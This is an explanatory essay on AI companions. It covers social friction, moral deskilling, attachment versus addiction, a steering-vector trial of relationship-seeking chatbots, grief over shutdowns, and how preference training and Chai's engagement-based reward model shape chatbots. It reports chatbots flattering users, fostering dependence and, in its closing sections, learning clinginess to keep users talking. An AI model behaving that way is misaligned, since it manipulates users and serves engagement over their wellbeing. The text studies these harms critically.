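Comfort-zone avoidance means turning to a chatbot because an encounter with a person feels risky or tiring. Critics can use the theory behind exposure therapy, a standard treatment for anxiety, to explain why this might do lasting harm. A person who fears a situation expects something bad to happen in it. Avoiding it brings immediate relief, which encourages the person to avoid it again, and they never find out whether the bad thing would have happened.

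Exposure therapy reverses this. The patient enters the feared situation, usually in graded steps, and learns that the disaster doesn't come or that it is bearable. A simple learning rule, based on a model of conditioning that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972, shows why the encounter itself matters:

$$\text{new expectation} = \text{old expectation} + \alpha \times (\text{outcome} - \text{old expectation})$$

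Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the person learns. Suppose the student expects a talk with his flatmate to be 8 out of 10 for unpleasantness, but it would actually be 3, and α is 0.3. His expectation falls to 6.5 after one conversation, about 5.5 after two and 4.7 after three. If he talks to the companion instead every night for a month, he has no outcome to learn from, so his expectation stays at 8.

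Therapists also warn about "safety behaviours", the precautions anxious people take to prevent a feared outcome. *Social friction vs. cognitive efficiency* applies the idea to learners who take their work to an AI because they dread a teacher's criticism. They feel better at once, but never learn that they can handle criticism, so the anxiety persists.

Turkle's fieldwork suggests that the temptation to avoid vulnerability is common. In the Harvard Gazette's *Lifting a few with my chatbot* (2024), she says the comment she hears most often is "I'd rather text than talk", and that people prefer texting because they feel less vulnerable. In her view, talking to a machine continues this retreat because it is even less risky than texting.

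#### Would the conversation have gone well?

The argument also assumes that the encounter would have gone better than the person feared. The best-known support for this is a 2014 paper by Nicholas Epley, a behavioural scientist at the University of Chicago, and Juliana Schroeder. They asked some Chicago commuters to talk to a stranger on the train and others to sit alone. Those who talked enjoyed the journey more. Other commuters, asked only to imagine the two journeys, predicted the opposite. People who expect strangers to be bad company will keep to themselves, so they won't find out that they are wrong.

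People sometimes judge each other more accurately than this. In De Freitas's first experiment, those who chatted online with a stranger had predicted the result fairly well, but typing to a stranger probably seemed less daunting than starting a conversation on a train.

The flatmate is a harder case than either, because she is angry and has a reason to be. She may shout, or tell the other flatmates what he called her. If the conversation turned out to be a 9, the same equation would raise the student's fear from 8 to 8.3. Epley's results make it plausible that shy people often expect too much trouble, but the avoidance argument is weakest here because we can't use a finding about friendly strangers to predict how a quarrel will go.

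The student might also use the app to rehearse, planning his opening sentence and then knocking on the door the next morning. A study that recorded only what he typed would not show whether he was rehearsing or avoiding the conversation, because that depends on whether he then speaks to her.

### What a partner without needs cannot teach

People learn patience by dealing with someone who is slow or dull, and they learn to see other points of view by dealing with someone who has reasons to disagree. They learn to apologise by hurting someone and having to put it right. A chatbot has no needs and nothing to forgive, so time with it offers little practice in any of this. Critics conclude that people who rely on AI companions will be slower to develop these skills, or will lose them.

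The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls this kind of loss "moral deskilling". Her 2015 paper "Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age" borrows the term from the sociology of work, where it describes how automation made the skills of machinists and artisans less valuable. Vallor follows Aristotle in thinking that people become good through practice. They learn how to comfort a grieving friend, or when to hold back a true but cruel remark, by trying repeatedly, and a technology that takes over the occasions for practice can leave them without the skill. Vallor wrote before modern chatbots, and one of her examples was social robots. She also argued that technology could improve moral skills if it gave people more chances to exercise them. MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI Can Help Us Live More Deliberately* applies a similar idea to AI, suggesting that frictionless communication may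 let "ethical virtues atrophy from disuse".

Anat Perry, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, is more concerned with feedback. In Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, she says that friction feels bad but that "we learn from it". A friend's irritation shows us how our behaviour affects others. If chatbots distort that information, she argues, people become worse at navigating the real social world. Her commentary *In defense of social friction* (2026) appeared in *Science* alongside *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which found that a single exchange with a flattering chatbot made people less willing to repair a conflict.

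Bloom imagines a teenager who never learns to notice when people are bored because his companion treats every monologue as fascinating. He also imagines a woman who forgets how to apologise because her digital friend never pushes back. He thinks something like this already happens to powerful people surrounded by flatterers.

If the student had knocked, his flatmate would have told him about the pans. He would have been embarrassed and would have had to see the kitchen from her side. He might have begun by saying he was sorry she felt that way, and she might have told him that this wasn't an apology. The companion could draft a better apology and explain what was wrong with the first. But he hasn't hurt the companion, so he doesn't need its forgiveness, and he can close the app if he dislikes its answer.

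Bloom points out that users can ask a companion for less flattery and more pushback. This would reduce the harm from false agreement, which is Perry's concern, but it wouldn't give the companion needs, so the student could practise hearing criticism but couldn't practise being responsible to someone.

#### Learning the wrong habits

Some researchers worry that chatbots also teach bad habits. Older research found that people take turns with computers and are polite to them, as they are with other people. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, propose that people now also carry habits from chatbots into conversations with each other, which they call "norm leakage". People find that they can give a chatbot curt orders and still get a friendly answer, and they may then speak the same way to other people.

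Gu and colleagues cite experiments in which everyone talked to the same GPT-4 model, but some participants believed it was a person called Alex. Those who knew it was an AI were more demanding towards it, and afterwards judged an unrelated person's work more harshly, by 0.24 standard deviations. This effect is small and was measured shortly after the conversation. Gu and colleagues say nobody knows how long such effects last or how large they are in ordinary life. They add that some people may practise patience with a chatbot instead.

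Turkle thinks that companions also change what people expect of one another. "We start to judge our human interactions by what the chatbot can deliver," she says in *Artificial Intimacy Is Changing Who We Are* (Hayes, 2026). A flatmate who takes two days to send a brief reply compares badly with an app that replies warmly in seconds.

#### How much practice people need

The argument about lost lessons is weakest in assuming that practice with people falls far enough to matter. Someone who has been apologising for thirty years is unlikely to forget how because he talks to a chatbot in the evenings, since he still has to apologise to colleagues and family. The student still has lectures, a family and seminar partners who interrupt him. If he talked to the companion every night and also settled things with his flatmate, he would miss none of these lessons. He would lose them only if the companion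 also took time from people or helped him avoid them. However, he could pick up bad habits from the chatbot and carry them over to people without seeing anyone less.

Young people are more at risk because they may turn to companions before they have learned these skills. Zohar and colleagues worry more about an adolescent still learning to form friendships and romances than about an older person with no living relatives or friends. In *Artificial Intimacy*, a review of Turkle's book, Cooperman (2026) quotes Turkle's prediction that generations who grow up with companions "won't develop the capacity for human reciprocity". Cooperman also cites teachers' reports of pupils who seem unable to put themselves in another child's place, though these reports don't establish whether chatbots are responsible.

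Chen and Hiniker's participants said that their companions had taught them new social skills, including better communication. They may be overestimating what they learned, but their accounts conflict with the claim that a partner without needs teaches nothing useful.

### Books, pets and therapists

If a lack of friction is harmful, the same objection would seem to apply to much else that people value. A novel makes no demands, a dog never criticises its owner, and a therapist listens for an hour without asking for sympathy in return.

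Zohar and colleagues consider whether their argument would also count against washing machines and spellcheckers, which remove effort too. They answer that those tools remove tedium that taught people little, while AI also removes effort that people benefit from. They are discussing intellectual work, and their answer applies to relationships only if some of the difficulty of dealing with people is useful, which is the point in dispute.

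Novels and dogs also differ from an always agreeable AI companion. A novel can't tell the student he was right, and reading it may mean following the thoughts of someone like his flatmate for three hundred pages. A dog needs food, walks and a vet, and a frightened puppy trusts people only after they have treated it gently for some time.

A therapist is the closest comparison, because therapists also give attention without asking for any back. But therapy sessions are limited and cost money, and a good therapist notices what a client is avoiding. By the second week, a good therapist would probably have asked the student whether he had spoken to his flatmate. The therapist would also hope that he eventually stops needing the sessions.

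These replies show that companions differ from books, pets and therapists, but critics still have to concede that a frictionless pastime isn't harmful in itself. Someone can read alone every evening for years and still be a good friend at weekends. The critics' case depends on the companion taking the place of a person. A companion is more likely to do that than a book because it answers the user, which is what people usually want from a friend.

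### Friction that only hurts

Much of the friction between people teaches them nothing useful. Someone whose partner mocks him every evening may learn to keep quiet, but out of fear rather than patience. Turkle writes of a flight from vulnerability, but it is entirely reasonable for a person who has just left a violent relationship to want to talk without being afraid.

Zohar and colleagues allow for this by proposing that the benefits of friction follow an inverted U, in which a moderate amount helps and too much overwhelms. The evidence they cite is about how much effort people put into tasks and how meaningful they find them, so it applies to quarrels only by analogy. The kind of friction also matters, since a loud argument with a fair-minded friend can be worth having, while a quiet remark from someone who despises you usually isn't. Friction probably teaches most when the other person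 is roughly fair, both people can answer back and the relationship can recover. The flatmate's complaint about the kitchen meets all three conditions, while bullying does not.

Companions may help people recognise bad treatment. Some of Chen and Hiniker's participants said that their AI relationship had raised their expectations of future partners and given them the confidence to wait for someone who would treat them well. Others developed expectations that no person could meet, or lost interest in looking for a partner. Someone who no longer tolerates cruelty and someone who no longer tolerates ordinary inconvenience might both say they have higher standards. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to know how the people they turned down had behaved, but Chen and Hiniker interviewed only the users.

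## Whether people become dependent on AI companions

A student who types to an AI companion for forty minutes a night may only have a habit, or he may have become attached to the companion, come to need it, or lost the ability to stop. Researchers describe such people as attached, dependent or addicted, but they don't agree on what those words mean, and part of the dispute over AI companions is about which word fits.

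### Attachment, dependence and addiction

In psychology, an attached person wants to stay close to someone, turns to them when distressed, gains confidence from them to explore the world, and becomes upset when they are apart, as a toddler in a playground does with a parent. Dolan, who reported on the review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots, sets out this classic test, which requires more than fondness or frequent use. Such attachment is healthy, so proving that the student was attached to his companion wouldn't show that anything was wrong with him.

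Reviewers define emotional dependence differently. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, describes it as frequent use with a felt need, even without loss of control or clear damage to the person's life. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* reserves the word for people who have lost some control or come to harm. A student who feels uneasy on evenings without the app but still hands in his essays on time is dependent by Vasiliu's definition but not by the stricter one.

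For behavioural addiction, many researchers use six signs proposed by the psychologist Mark Griffiths:

| Sign | What it would look like in someone with an AI companion |
|---|---|
| Salience | The companion dominates the person's thoughts and day |
| Mood modification | The person chats in order to feel different |
| Tolerance | The person needs more and more time with it |
| Withdrawal | The person feels distressed when unable to chat |
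| Conflict | Chatting damages relationships, work or study |
| Relapse | The person tries to stop and fails |

Some of these signs are weak evidence of dependence by themselves. Anyone who reads a novel to cheer up is modifying their mood, and people in love often think about their partners all day. Conflict and relapse matter most, because enthusiasts don't usually seriously damage their lives or repeatedly try to give up what they enjoy.

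No diagnostic manual lists chatbot addiction. According to Vasiliu, the American Psychiatric Association's manual recognises gambling disorder and names internet gaming disorder as a condition that needs more research. The World Health Organization's classification includes gambling disorder and gaming disorder. The absence of chatbot addiction from both is only weak evidence that no such disorder exists, since the WHO adopted gaming disorder in 2019, decades after people began to worry about video games.

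Vasiliu describes one patient who came close to meeting the criteria. He was a 50-year-old man with a history of depression but no earlier addictions, who had ChatGPT play a woman modelled on an idol he admired. He then created five virtual lovers based on her, spent about two hours a day with them, and couldn't stop thinking about her. Two hours a day is not an extraordinary amount of time, but his use became a clinical problem because it damaged his sleep and work. He and his psychiatrist agreed to replace the lovers with two sisterly characters and to drop romance from the conversations. He improved over the next ten days without giving up chatbots.

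### What the questionnaires measure

Researchers have written at least seven questionnaires to measure problematic chatbot use. One of them, the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, has 11 items on problems such as preoccupation and loss of control. In a test on 1,040 Taiwanese adults, people who scored higher used ChatGPT for longer and were more depressed.

Such questionnaires can produce alarming figures, but the ones Vasiliu cites cover AI use in general. In a study of Chinese adolescents, 17% were dependent on AI at first and 24% a semester later. In another study, 33% of 248 Zimbabwean undergraduates showed addictive patterns, but it was largely about academic work. Depending on ChatGPT to write essays is a problem, but a different one from needing a companion to get through the evening.

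Some research groups now measure attachment and dependence separately. In Research@SMU (2026), Professor Hartanto describes how one team developed an AI Attachment Scale in five studies of 1,259 people from Singapore and the United States, along with a separate scale for dependency. He says that without such measures, researchers can't easily tell whether they are studying attachment, dependency, liking or just use of the technology.

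Surveys of companion users can have trouble telling dependence from a good relationship, because the two share some signs. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a survey of 123 Replika users, recruited from social media groups, in which people with better relationships with their chatbot also showed more signs of dependence, including withdrawal. The same pattern would appear among married couples, since people with good marriages miss their partners more. The finding therefore does not by itself show that the bond traps people, though critics can take it that way.

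*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* summarises another study of Replika users, in which those who were lonely, trusted the chatbot or thought of it as a person reported more problematic use. The loneliness may have come before the problematic use.

### A chatbot with adjustable warmth

The best evidence on how dependence might begin comes from the UK trial by Kirk and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. They based it on a distinction from addiction research between liking, the pleasure an activity gives, and wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but the neuroscientists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed that in addiction, repeated drug use strengthens the wanting while the pleasure stays the same or fades. A smoker, for example, can crave cigarettes he no longer enjoys. Kirk and colleagues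 wanted to know whether a chatbot that invites a bond could have a milder version of this effect.

To vary how strongly the chatbot did so, they altered the inner workings of Llama-3.1-70B, a model that Meta lets anyone download. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers and transforms them through many layers before it produces the next word. The researchers generated about 16,000 training examples, each pairing a reply that sought a relationship with one that avoided it. They then searched for a single list of numbers, called a steering vector, that made the relationship-seeking replies more likely when added at one layer and less likely when subtracted:

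$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

Here *h* is the numbers the model computed at that layer, *v* is the steering vector and λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the chatbot joked, claimed feelings and experiences of its own, confided in users and acted as though it was invested in them. At λ = −1 it was cold and formal, and at λ = 0 it behaved as Meta had trained it to.

Written instructions would have been simpler than steering the model, but users can persuade a chatbot to ignore them. In simulated conversations where users asked the chatbot to change its manner partway through, models following written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25.

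The vector also made the chatbot more sycophantic. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% to 89% over a slightly wider range of doses than the trial used. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of a warm manner from the effect of being agreed with.

After testing the doses on 297 people, Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of five doses, from −1 to 1. Of the 2,028 UK adults who enrolled, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 finished the study. They chatted for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed personal topics such as health, careers and relationships, and half debated British policy. Half had a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, though this made little difference to most results. A separate group of 1,506 adults had one session with the chatbot, and most answered questions again about a month later.

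#### Liking fell slightly

After each conversation, participants rated how engaging the chatbot was from 0 to 100. In the first session, people with a relationship-seeking version (λ above 0) rated it 11 points higher than people with a relationship-avoiding one (λ below 0). By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points.

About half of the change came from people getting somewhat bored with the relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot, and the rest came from people getting used to the relationship-avoiding ones. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points a session, or about 3 points over the month, while ratings of the relationship-avoiding versions rose by 0.19 points a session, or nearly 4. People found the two about equally helpful throughout.

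Similarly, personal conversations were at first 2.6 points more engaging than political ones, but this advantage faded so quickly that there was no clear difference over the whole month.

#### Wanting was higher

Once a week, participants also answered questions about their bond with the chatbot, and at the end they rated how likely they were to seek AI companionship in future. Averaged over these answers, people with relationship-seeking versions scored higher on every measure:

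| Measure (0–100) | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding |
|---|---|
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Relying on the chatbot | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |

The trial assigned people to versions at random, so the relationship-seeking manner caused these differences. The 6-point difference in sadness, which the researchers call separation distress, is the trial's clearest sign of emotional dependence, though it comes from a single question. People who had only one session showed no such increase in interest in AI companionship a month later, so the effect seems to require repeated contact.

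Participants also rated the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Their sadness rose over the month in every group, by about 1.9 points a week, and slightly faster with the warmer versions. They also felt less understood each week. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as people wanting the relationship more while getting less from it. But most of the rise in sadness came in the fourth week, when the conversations were ending for good rather than pausing until Monday. People may have been sorry that something pleasant was ending, rather than feeling a craving that built from week to week.

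The researchers also looked for signs of attachment in people's behavior. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. 44% said goodbye, and the odds of doing so were twice as high as among people who had met the chatbot only once. Some of this is probably politeness, because people often said goodbye to the coldest chatbot too, and on average the relationship-seeking versions didn't get significantly more goodbyes than the relationship-avoiding ones.

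#### The strongest dose was not the most effective

Liking, sadness at parting and interest in future companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5. At λ = 1 the chatbot put some people off, perhaps because a program seems false when it gushes and claims to have had a childhood. With addictive drugs, by contrast, larger doses usually create more dependence.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because ordinary chatbots were already closer to the most effective dose of relationship-seeking than to the dose that put people off. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that models were becoming more relationship-seeking each year. The typical 2025 model behaved like their chatbot at a dose of about 0.28.

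#### One extra case in 23

Averages can hide a minority who respond differently, so the researchers estimated whether each person's liking and wanting rose or fell over the month. Both rose for 45% of participants and both fell for 18%. Another 14% liked the chatbot more without wanting it more. The remaining 23% wanted it more but liked it less, which the researchers call a signal of dependency formation.

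That figure covers everyone in the trial, including people who spent the month debating tax policy with a cold chatbot. To find out what a relationship-seeking manner adds, Kirk and colleagues compared the warm and cold versions and reported an odds ratio of 1.28. Suppose that 21% of people with a cold version end up in this group. Their odds are 0.21 ÷ 0.79, or about 0.27. Multiplying by 1.28 gives odds of 0.34, which is a probability of about 25%. The "number needed to harm", a measure borrowed from medicine, is one divided by the difference between the two risks:

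$$\text{number needed to harm} = \frac{1}{0.254 - 0.210} \approx 23$$

For every 23 people who talk to a warm version of the AI instead of a cold one, one more will come to want it more while liking it less. Talking to a warm version about personal matters, which is closer to how people use companions, produced one extra case for every 11 people compared with discussing politics with a cold version.

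The term "number needed to harm" makes these results sound more dramatic than they are. Someone could be counted in the 23% without being harmed, if they enjoyed the chatbot a little less each week and were a little sadder when the study ended. The researchers also tested only for an increase. Chance alone would produce one this large about 2.5% of the time, or 5% if equally large decreases were counted too, which is the usual cut-off. The evidence for the figure of 11 is stronger, with a corresponding probability of 0.2%.

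Liking fell for 41% of participants and wanting rose for 68%, so if the two were unrelated, about 28% would have shown both changes by chance. The actual figure was lower, at 23%, and in most people liking and wanting moved in the same direction. The trial is good evidence that a warm manner makes people somewhat more attached, and weaker evidence that an addiction-like process had begun in nearly a quarter of them.

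#### No lasting benefit

After four weeks, people with relationship-seeking versions were no better off than the rest in emotional health (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations) or social health (0.04), so there was no gain in either to offset their greater attachment. They felt about 2.5 points more positive straight after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the month. In De Freitas's week-long trial, the relief held roughly steady after the first day, so a week may be too short for the decline to show.

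People who spent the month discussing personal matters ended with about the same emotional health as those who had only one session, while those who debated politics ended with slightly better emotional health than the one-session group. Kirk and colleagues suggest that personal conversations do no direct harm but take time that people could have spent on something more useful. This comparison is weaker evidence because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one session or a month of them.

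The trial is also a poor test of addiction. Its participants were a cross-section of British adults, most of whom had never used AI for company. They were paid to have short conversations on a fixed schedule, so they had no chance to lose control of their use, talk late into the night, or try to quit and fail. The effects might be much larger in lonely people who choose the app, name the character and can talk for as long as they like. They might also be smaller, because people who aren't paid each week to use an app can drop it when they get bored.

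### What users write on Reddit

People who choose their own companions describe stronger feelings. For *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities about AI companions and found 8,207 descriptions of an exchange between a person and a chatbot. They sorted the chatbots into ten roles, such as soulmate, coach and philosopher, and checked the harms users described against Griffiths' six signs of addiction.

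In the posts, chatbots acting as romantic partners were associated with mood modification (38%) and strong attachment (15%). Those acting as coaches and guardians were more often associated with disruption to daily life (25% and 19%). People who ask a chatbot to coach them may already be struggling with work or relationships, or users may let a coach direct decisions that they would never leave to a romantic partner. The posts aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

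These percentages describe what people wrote about and don't measure how many users are addicted. People post when something has gone unusually well or badly, and for the largest community the researchers chose only popular posts. They also inferred the signs of addiction from the text and changed one of them. Griffiths defines tolerance as needing more of an activity to get the same effect, but Agarwal and colleagues relabelled it "attachment to chatbot". A user who writes lovingly about a companion could therefore seem to show a sign of addiction without having increased their use.

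The University of British Columbia's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) describes a smaller study in which Karen Shen and others at the university checked 334 Reddit posts against the same six signs. They concluded that some people are developing addictive patterns that affect their daily lives, and that chatbot design may be partly responsible. Reports of trying and failing to quit are better evidence of addiction than statements of love for a companion, though nobody can tell how common these failed attempts are.

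In *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, the psychiatrists Treuer and Incze (2026) propose a framework that treats heavy chatbot use as a behavioural addiction. They are most concerned about people prone to psychosis, because intensive use may reinforce false beliefs and, in rare cases, contribute to psychotic symptoms. Their article is a viewpoint based on early clinical observations, so it gives doctors a reason to ask patients about chatbots but little evidence that the disorder exists.

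### When a companion changes or disappears

Companies sometimes change or shut down an AI companion overnight. Users don't choose the timing, so these events are close to a natural experiment on what happens when people lose a companion.

In February 2023 Replika removed erotic role-play after an Italian regulator raised concerns about children, and some adult subscribers felt that a lover had rejected them. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced the model behind ChatGPT with GPT-5, which users found colder. De Freitas and others analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each change (Boles, 2026, *Chatbot attachment issues*). The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else".

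Among posts that expressed this kind of loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with phrases such as "can't cope". De Freitas cautions that these phrases are not diagnoses, and that people who post on Reddit probably use these apps more than most users do. Some of the negative posts must have come from customers who were simply annoyed that a product they paid for had got worse.

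Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, looked for the same pattern across 30 changes and closures on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. They compared posts on each platform's forum with an estimate of what people would have posted without the change, using unrelated forums to account for wider trends. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal feeling all rose immediately. The increases tended to be larger when the change removed whatever had sustained the relationship and, for several outcomes, when the company gave users little help with the transition.

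The way Do and colleagues chose events probably inflates the average effect. They included a change only if it cut users off from their companion completely or had already drawn a documented negative reaction, so updates that nobody minded never entered the analysis. They also tracked forums rather than individuals, so a rise in distress could partly reflect upset people arriving to post. Neither problem explains why more severe disruptions tended to produce more distress, which is the more informative result.

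Do and colleagues also summarise earlier work on individual losses. When the companion app Soulmate closed, Jaime Banks collected accounts from 58 users, many of whom described the loss as a death, sometimes literally, and tried to recreate their companion on another platform. In a separate experiment, people warned before an AI interaction ended felt less loss than people cut off suddenly, and the warning helped strongly attached people most.

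#### Grief or withdrawal

Vasiliu writes that the anger and distress of Replika users resembled withdrawal. They also resembled grief, which people don't take as a sign of addiction when a widow mourns her husband. Distress after a loss shows that something mattered to a person, but not that the person had lost control or that having it had harmed them.

What people do after losing a companion is a better clue to whether they were addicted. A smoker who can't get his usual brand will smoke another for the nicotine, but many people who lose a companion want that particular one back. Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, reviewed 14 studies of people whose companions had changed or disappeared. Some users exported their chat histories and wrote instructions to recreate the same personality elsewhere. Others gave up chatbots altogether,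 which would be surprising if they were addicted to chatting. The reviewers conclude that the experience resembles a break-up or a bereavement, and that the evidence does not establish a clinical disorder.

Grief doesn't rule out dependence, though. Someone who mourns a particular companion may also have been unable to sleep without it. People also feel discomfort when chatbots other than companions are unavailable. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, cites work in which people felt "incompleteness" when they couldn't reach AI systems, a feeling many people also have when they leave their phone at home.

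De Freitas told Boles that attachment to an AI can bring security and support that make people more resilient. He doesn't think attachment is a problem in itself, and sees the risk in what the company might do to users who have become attached. On this view, users can suffer serious harm without being addicted or doing anything unreasonable, because they rely on something the company can change at any time.

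### The case against calling it addiction

The psychologist Onour Impram, of Marmara University in Istanbul, and Attila Szabo, of Széchenyi István University in Hungary, led the review that found neither true attachment nor a distinct addiction. Dolan reports that they wanted to see what researchers had measured before accepting labels such as "attachment" and "addiction". They checked each study against strict definitions. They also considered robots, scripted chatbots and modern language models separately, because people form different kinds of bond with a furry robot on their lap than with an app that can discuss a divorce.

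Impram and Szabo's review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* covered 12 studies, including a survey in which thirty students wrote that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. They don't consider turning to a chatbot for reassurance a disorder unless the person loses control over the habit, lets it crowd out the rest of life, or continues despite conflict and real harm. They found that people's involvement with chatbots varies widely and that no single path leads from warm feelings to a clinical disorder.

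Impram and Szabo are right to criticize loose language, but their review is limited evidence that addiction doesn't happen. The records of the original literature search had not survived, so they rechecked their sources and ended up with a set they call non-exhaustive. The review also mixed companion apps with machines as different as remote-controlled field robots. Most importantly, studies that never measured loss of control can't show that users stayed in control. Impram and Szabo conclude that researchers haven't shown addiction, which is a weaker claim than saying researchers have looked properly and found none.

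De Freitas disagrees with them about attachment. A Harvard article on his research describes companions as "hyper attachment objects" because they combine instant access and steady affirmation with little risk of rejection. In one study it describes, Replika users rated their companion as closer than anyone they knew except a family member, whereas users of a general-purpose assistant ranked it below their human relationships. But feeling close to a companion meets only part of the classic test of attachment. A researcher would also have to show that the companion gives people the confidence to go out and do things, as a parent watching from a bench does for a toddler. If it keeps them at home, it may comfort them without being an attachment figure in the full sense.

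Ordinary people become slightly more attached to a chatbot within a month if it has a relationship-seeking manner, and some committed users become very distressed when they lose a companion. A few people, such as Vasiliu's patient, suffer clear harm. Nobody has shown how many users lose control of their use, or that chatbot use causes this in people who wouldn't otherwise have become absorbed in something else, such as gaming or online pornography.

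### What would settle the dispute

The most useful experiment would take companions away from people who already rely on them. *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (Dolan, 2026) describes a Stanford-led trial with this design. Regular ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for two weeks and felt less lonely, but most of them had used AI mainly for everyday tasks. Researchers could repeat the trial with people who talk to a companion every day. One group would keep the companion, another would give it up for a month, and a third would give up a different pastime, such as a favourite game. Researchers would need the third group to distinguish withdrawal from the irritation of losing any routine.

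If AI companions are addictive, people who give them up should have stronger cravings than people who give up a game, and more of them should go back despite promising not to. If using a companion is only a habit, they should feel restless for a few days and then be fine. Researchers could distinguish addiction from grief by offering some of these people a different chatbot that is just as warm. It should relieve those who crave sympathy but do little for those who miss a particular character.

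Such a trial would need safeguards, because some users say a companion has kept them alive. Researchers would have to leave out anyone at risk of suicide, and those may be the people who depend on companions most.

A month-long trial also couldn't show whether use escalates over a year. Researchers would need the apps' own records to see whether people spend more and more time chatting and how often they delete an app and reinstall it. They would also have to consider the app's design, since a character that pleads with users who try to say goodbye could keep someone talking who wasn't addicted. Clinicians would then need to interview the heaviest users about sleep, work and relationships. They could adapt the WHO's criteria for gaming disorder, which require that a person has lost control over gaming, puts it ahead of other interests and continues despite harm, normally for at least 12 months.

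Kirk and colleagues' UK trial could also be extended to test for milder dependence. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people who chatted for longer reported more emotional dependence, but they had chosen how long to chat, so the dependence may have come first. An extended UK trial could add a group with no chatbot and let everyone else talk for as long as they liked. If people with the warm version talked more and enjoyed it less as the weeks passed, and slept worse than people with no chatbot, Impram and Szabo would have much less reason to doubt.

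## How training and app design keep people talking

In the UK trial, people who talked to a warm chatbot became more attached to it than people who talked to a cold version of the same model. A chatbot's makers decide how warm it is, so at least some of this attachment comes from choices they could reverse. But over the month, people with the cold versions also grew sadder about parting with them, so some attachment may come from regular conversation alone.

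Makers of AI companions influence how long people talk to them through training and app design. Training shapes the model's replies, and the app's design determines what the companion remembers, when it sends notifications and what costs money.

### How ratings teach a chatbot to be warm

A newly built language model only continues text. Developers turn it into a chatbot partly through preference training, which adjusts it towards the responses that people rate more highly. Suppose a model drafts two replies to a student who has quarrelled with his flatmate. Reply A tells him that he deserves to feel comfortable at home, and reply B asks whether he does his share of the cleaning. A rater picks the better one. From many thousands of such choices, developers train a second model, called a reward model, to give every reply a score *r* that predicts what raters will choose:

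$$P(\text{rater prefers A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If reply A scores 2 and reply B scores 1, the reward model predicts that 73% of raters would choose A. The developers then adjust the chatbot so that its replies score higher.

Training on raters' preferences can turn a slight preference for warmth into consistently warm replies. If only 55% of raters prefer the warm reply, it still scores higher, so the chatbot scores best by being warm every time rather than 55% of the time. Developers usually limit this effect by penalising the chatbot for moving too far from its original behaviour. Raters also tend to favour replies that agree with them, so a chatbot can learn flattery in the same way.

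Kirk and colleagues object that this kind of training relies on brief, isolated interactions, while people use the chatbot for months. In their trial, the warm versions became less appealing with use, so first impressions overestimate how much people will enjoy warmth later. The warm versions were still slightly more engaging after a month, though, so raters with longer experience might prefer less warmth, but probably not a cold chatbot.

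Kirk and colleagues found that models have become more relationship-seeking, by almost one point a year on a 10-point scale. Preference training may also explain this trend, but the study didn't establish the cause, and developers choose their chatbots' personalities too.

### Training on whether users reply

Chai Research, which makes the companion app Chai, replaced the raters with its own users. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company took 50 million partial conversations and labelled each of the chatbot's replies 1 if the user sent another message and 0 if the conversation ended there. The company also considered labels based on star ratings and on whether users had asked for a different reply.

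They trained a reward model on these labels without changing the chatbot itself. For each message, the app generated several possible replies (four in the early tests) and sent the one with the highest score:

$$\text{reply sent} = \underset{r \,\in\, \{r_1, \ldots, r_4\}}{\operatorname{argmax}} \; P(\text{user answers } r)$$

The company compared this system with the ordinary chatbot on groups of at least 10,000 new users. Conversations became up to 70% longer, and user retention rose by more than 30%, which would mean, for example, that more than 13 in every 100 new users came back instead of 10. The gains grew steadily as the researchers added training data, with no sign of levelling off.

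Irvine and colleagues assume that people keep talking because the replies captivate them, but their labels don't distinguish captivated users from annoyed or polite ones. If a user says she is going to bed and the companion wishes her good night, the conversation ends and the reply is labelled 0. If the companion complains that she is leaving too soon and she apologises, the reply is labelled 1. A companion trained this way could become clingy without anyone at the company deciding that it should.

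### What the apps earn money from

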